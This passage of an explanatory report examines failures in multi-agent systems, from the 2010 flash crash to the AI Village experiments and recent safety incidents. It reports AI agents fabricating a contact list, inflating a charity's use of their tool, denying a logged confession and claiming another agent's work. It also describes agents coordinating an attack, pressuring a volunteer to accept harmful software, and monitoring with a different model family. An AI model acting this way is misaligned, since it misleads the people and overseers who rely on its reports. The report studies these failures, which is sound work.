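The *flash crash* of May 6, 2010 involved many more programs and far more money. US share prices were already down that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported on the causes in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but the commissions themselves took no position on the findings. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the staffs' account.

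The crash began in the market for E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Several kinds of trader took part.

| Trader | Aim | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual fund company | protect its share holdings against a fall | sold E-minis through an automated program |
| High-frequency traders | trade very often while holding few contracts | bought from the fund, then resold quickly |
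| Cross-market traders | profit from price gaps between markets | bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall |
| Dealers in individual shares | earn money by offering to buy and sell | paused, offered less or withdrew |

At 2:32 p.m., the fund's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of waiting offers to buy them had already fallen by 55% since the morning. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the same company used some manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

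High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. Then they began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000, but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

This was a problem for a program that treated volume as a sign of demand. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers want to hold them. The fund's program did sell faster as volume rose.

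At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. But many dealers' programs had separately paused their trading in individual shares. So few offers remained that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A pause can therefore help when it applies to everyone in a market, but do harm when many traders stop at once while others must still trade.

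### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on the fund. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) points out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The second point agrees with the staff's figures, which show that the fund sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before 2:45. The first is less convincing, because total volume included contracts that fast traders were reselling to each other. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were reducing their holdings for the longer term sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the fund's 35,000 were over two fifths of that.

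In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trades from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders, whose combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. During the crash, the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same as on the three previous days. Their usual behaviour contributed to the crash because it had different effects once the fund was selling and other buyers were scarce, which tests on ordinary days might well have missed.

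In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he did not intend to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found that large imbalances between buy and sell orders far from the current price, like those his orders created, had little or no relation to later price movements. They also found growing delays in published trade data that began at about the same time as the crash, but could not determine whether these were a cause or a symptom. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays the main cause.

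Aldrich and colleagues note that nobody can rerun the afternoon of the crash and that researchers do not have the trading programs' code. In their simulation, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to those who trade on what they think shares are worth. If this is right, the market became fragile when it lost some of its variety, because fast traders can pass contracts around but need other traders who want to keep them.

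### The AI Village

The AI Village is closer to a mixed team, because its members usually work towards a common goal. AI Digest, which tracks the abilities of AI systems, started it in 2025. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes its first 30 days, when four agents raised $2,000 for charity. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the project after it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents have run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. Each agent has its own computer and can use a group chat, email and shared documents. Most goals last from one to three weeks. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site and stresses that it is not a controlled experiment.

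Some of the best division of labour came from having one agent check the others' work. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 joined a group preparing an event and tested the materials as a shy guest with no technical knowledge. AI Digest recorded that it found outdated times on a sign, a faulty web page and an activity where such a guest would get stuck, and that these problems were gone by the end of the day. The fresh view clearly helped, but a new copy of a model already in the group might have found the same faults.

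Agents also repeated each other's work, partly because of how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent must choose what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version. It starts its next session from this summary, which may contain a conclusion without the reasons for it or doubts about it. Kozobarich reports that agents wrote guides without directing newcomers to them, and rediscovered lessons they had already written down. Giving agents a way to search the Village's history did not solve this.

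Plans could also grow far beyond the task. When the agents discussed how to use a tool for asking humans to do jobs, Claude Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the group had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, while OpenAI's o3 designed a flowchart for the data. The agents praised each other's additions, and the project failed because it had become too complex.

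### False reports in a shared record

Errors did more harm when other agents relied on them. In 2025, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every agent came to believe the list was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Carrigan recounts this in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, drawing on AI Digest's review of the year.

A false claim can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat it. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved that interpretation in memory for later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries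 and had cut its screening time by 90%.

In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was one of them, then confidently denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the message with its time stamp, but other agents began to doubt it, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. In the same game, a DeepSeek agent mistook badly indented code from GPT-5 for a secret signal, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

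These failures occurred both between models from different developers and between models from the same developer. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a single day in the Village, describes another case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took credit for something Claude Opus 4.5 had written, then searched its own blog for a reader's comment that was on Opus's blog. Copies of one model could lose information in their memory summaries in the same way, so the Village does not show how much of the trouble comes from mixing models.

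An agent whose reports contradict each other may still have done the work. In July 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was promoting automatic code checks to the other agents, and the share of code repositories it reported as using them jumped from 8% to 50% within hours. AI Digest found that the agent did reach 50% on July 2, using a script that installed the checks in bulk.

AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports one comparison that isolates the effect of communication. Agents competing at computer games announced in a chat which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the competition without the chat, agents stayed with the first game they found. The comparison does not test the effect of mixing models.

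When the Village repeated its charity drive in 2026, newer models raised less than the original agents had in 2025, according to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*. In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, Kozobarich saw agents put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into finding donors, but the agents also had rules against contacting strangers. Comparing the two years therefore can't separate the effects of better models, a different group of agents and different conditions.

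### Failures in system logs

A more systematic approach is to collect logs from many systems and label the failures in the same way. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs, and then applied it to more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. They sorted the failures into three groups:

- **system design**, such as agents that repeat steps or do not know when to stop;
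- **misalignment between agents**, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification;
- **checking**, such as accepting a result without verifying it properly.

All three groups have parallels in the Village. But the study seems to have run each of its seven systems on one model at a time, with agents that differed mainly in their assigned roles. If so, the resemblance suggests that repeated work and poor checking can occur without mixing models, but the logs cannot show whether mixing makes them more frequent.

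### Incidents with one developer's agents

The best-documented recent safety incidents are weak evidence about mixed teams because each centred on one developer's models. Anderson reviewed three prominent cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026. In one, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. In another, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories while one pressed a volunteer to accept harmful software. Mythos 5 also used accounts created by "other agents" that Anderson does not identify. In the third, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude agents.

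Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because something in a shared environment that leads one instance to misbehave may affect many similar instances at once. This is a reasonable precaution, but the incidents did not test whether such a monitor would have caught the problem.

### What shared protocols leave open

Developers have begun to agree on standard ways for agents to connect. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, specifies how an AI application finds and uses outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a description of its skills and accept tasks from other agents. The protocol also defines labels for a task's status, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Agents from different companies can therefore exchange requests and files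 without their developers writing a new connection for every pair.

A standard format leaves much of a message's meaning unspecified. In the maze experiments, "(1,2) is open" would be a valid message whether the first number meant the row or the column. Developers can fix that by adding separate fields for rows and columns, but extra fields would not have made the claim about Heifer true. An agent can also mark a task "completed" when it has stopped too early or misunderstood the goal. A common format does not reconcile different aims either, since the two booksellers' programs read each other's prices correctly. An agent that depends on an unfamiliar agent's work still needs its own test of the result, like the measured success rates in Klukas and Neary's contracts.
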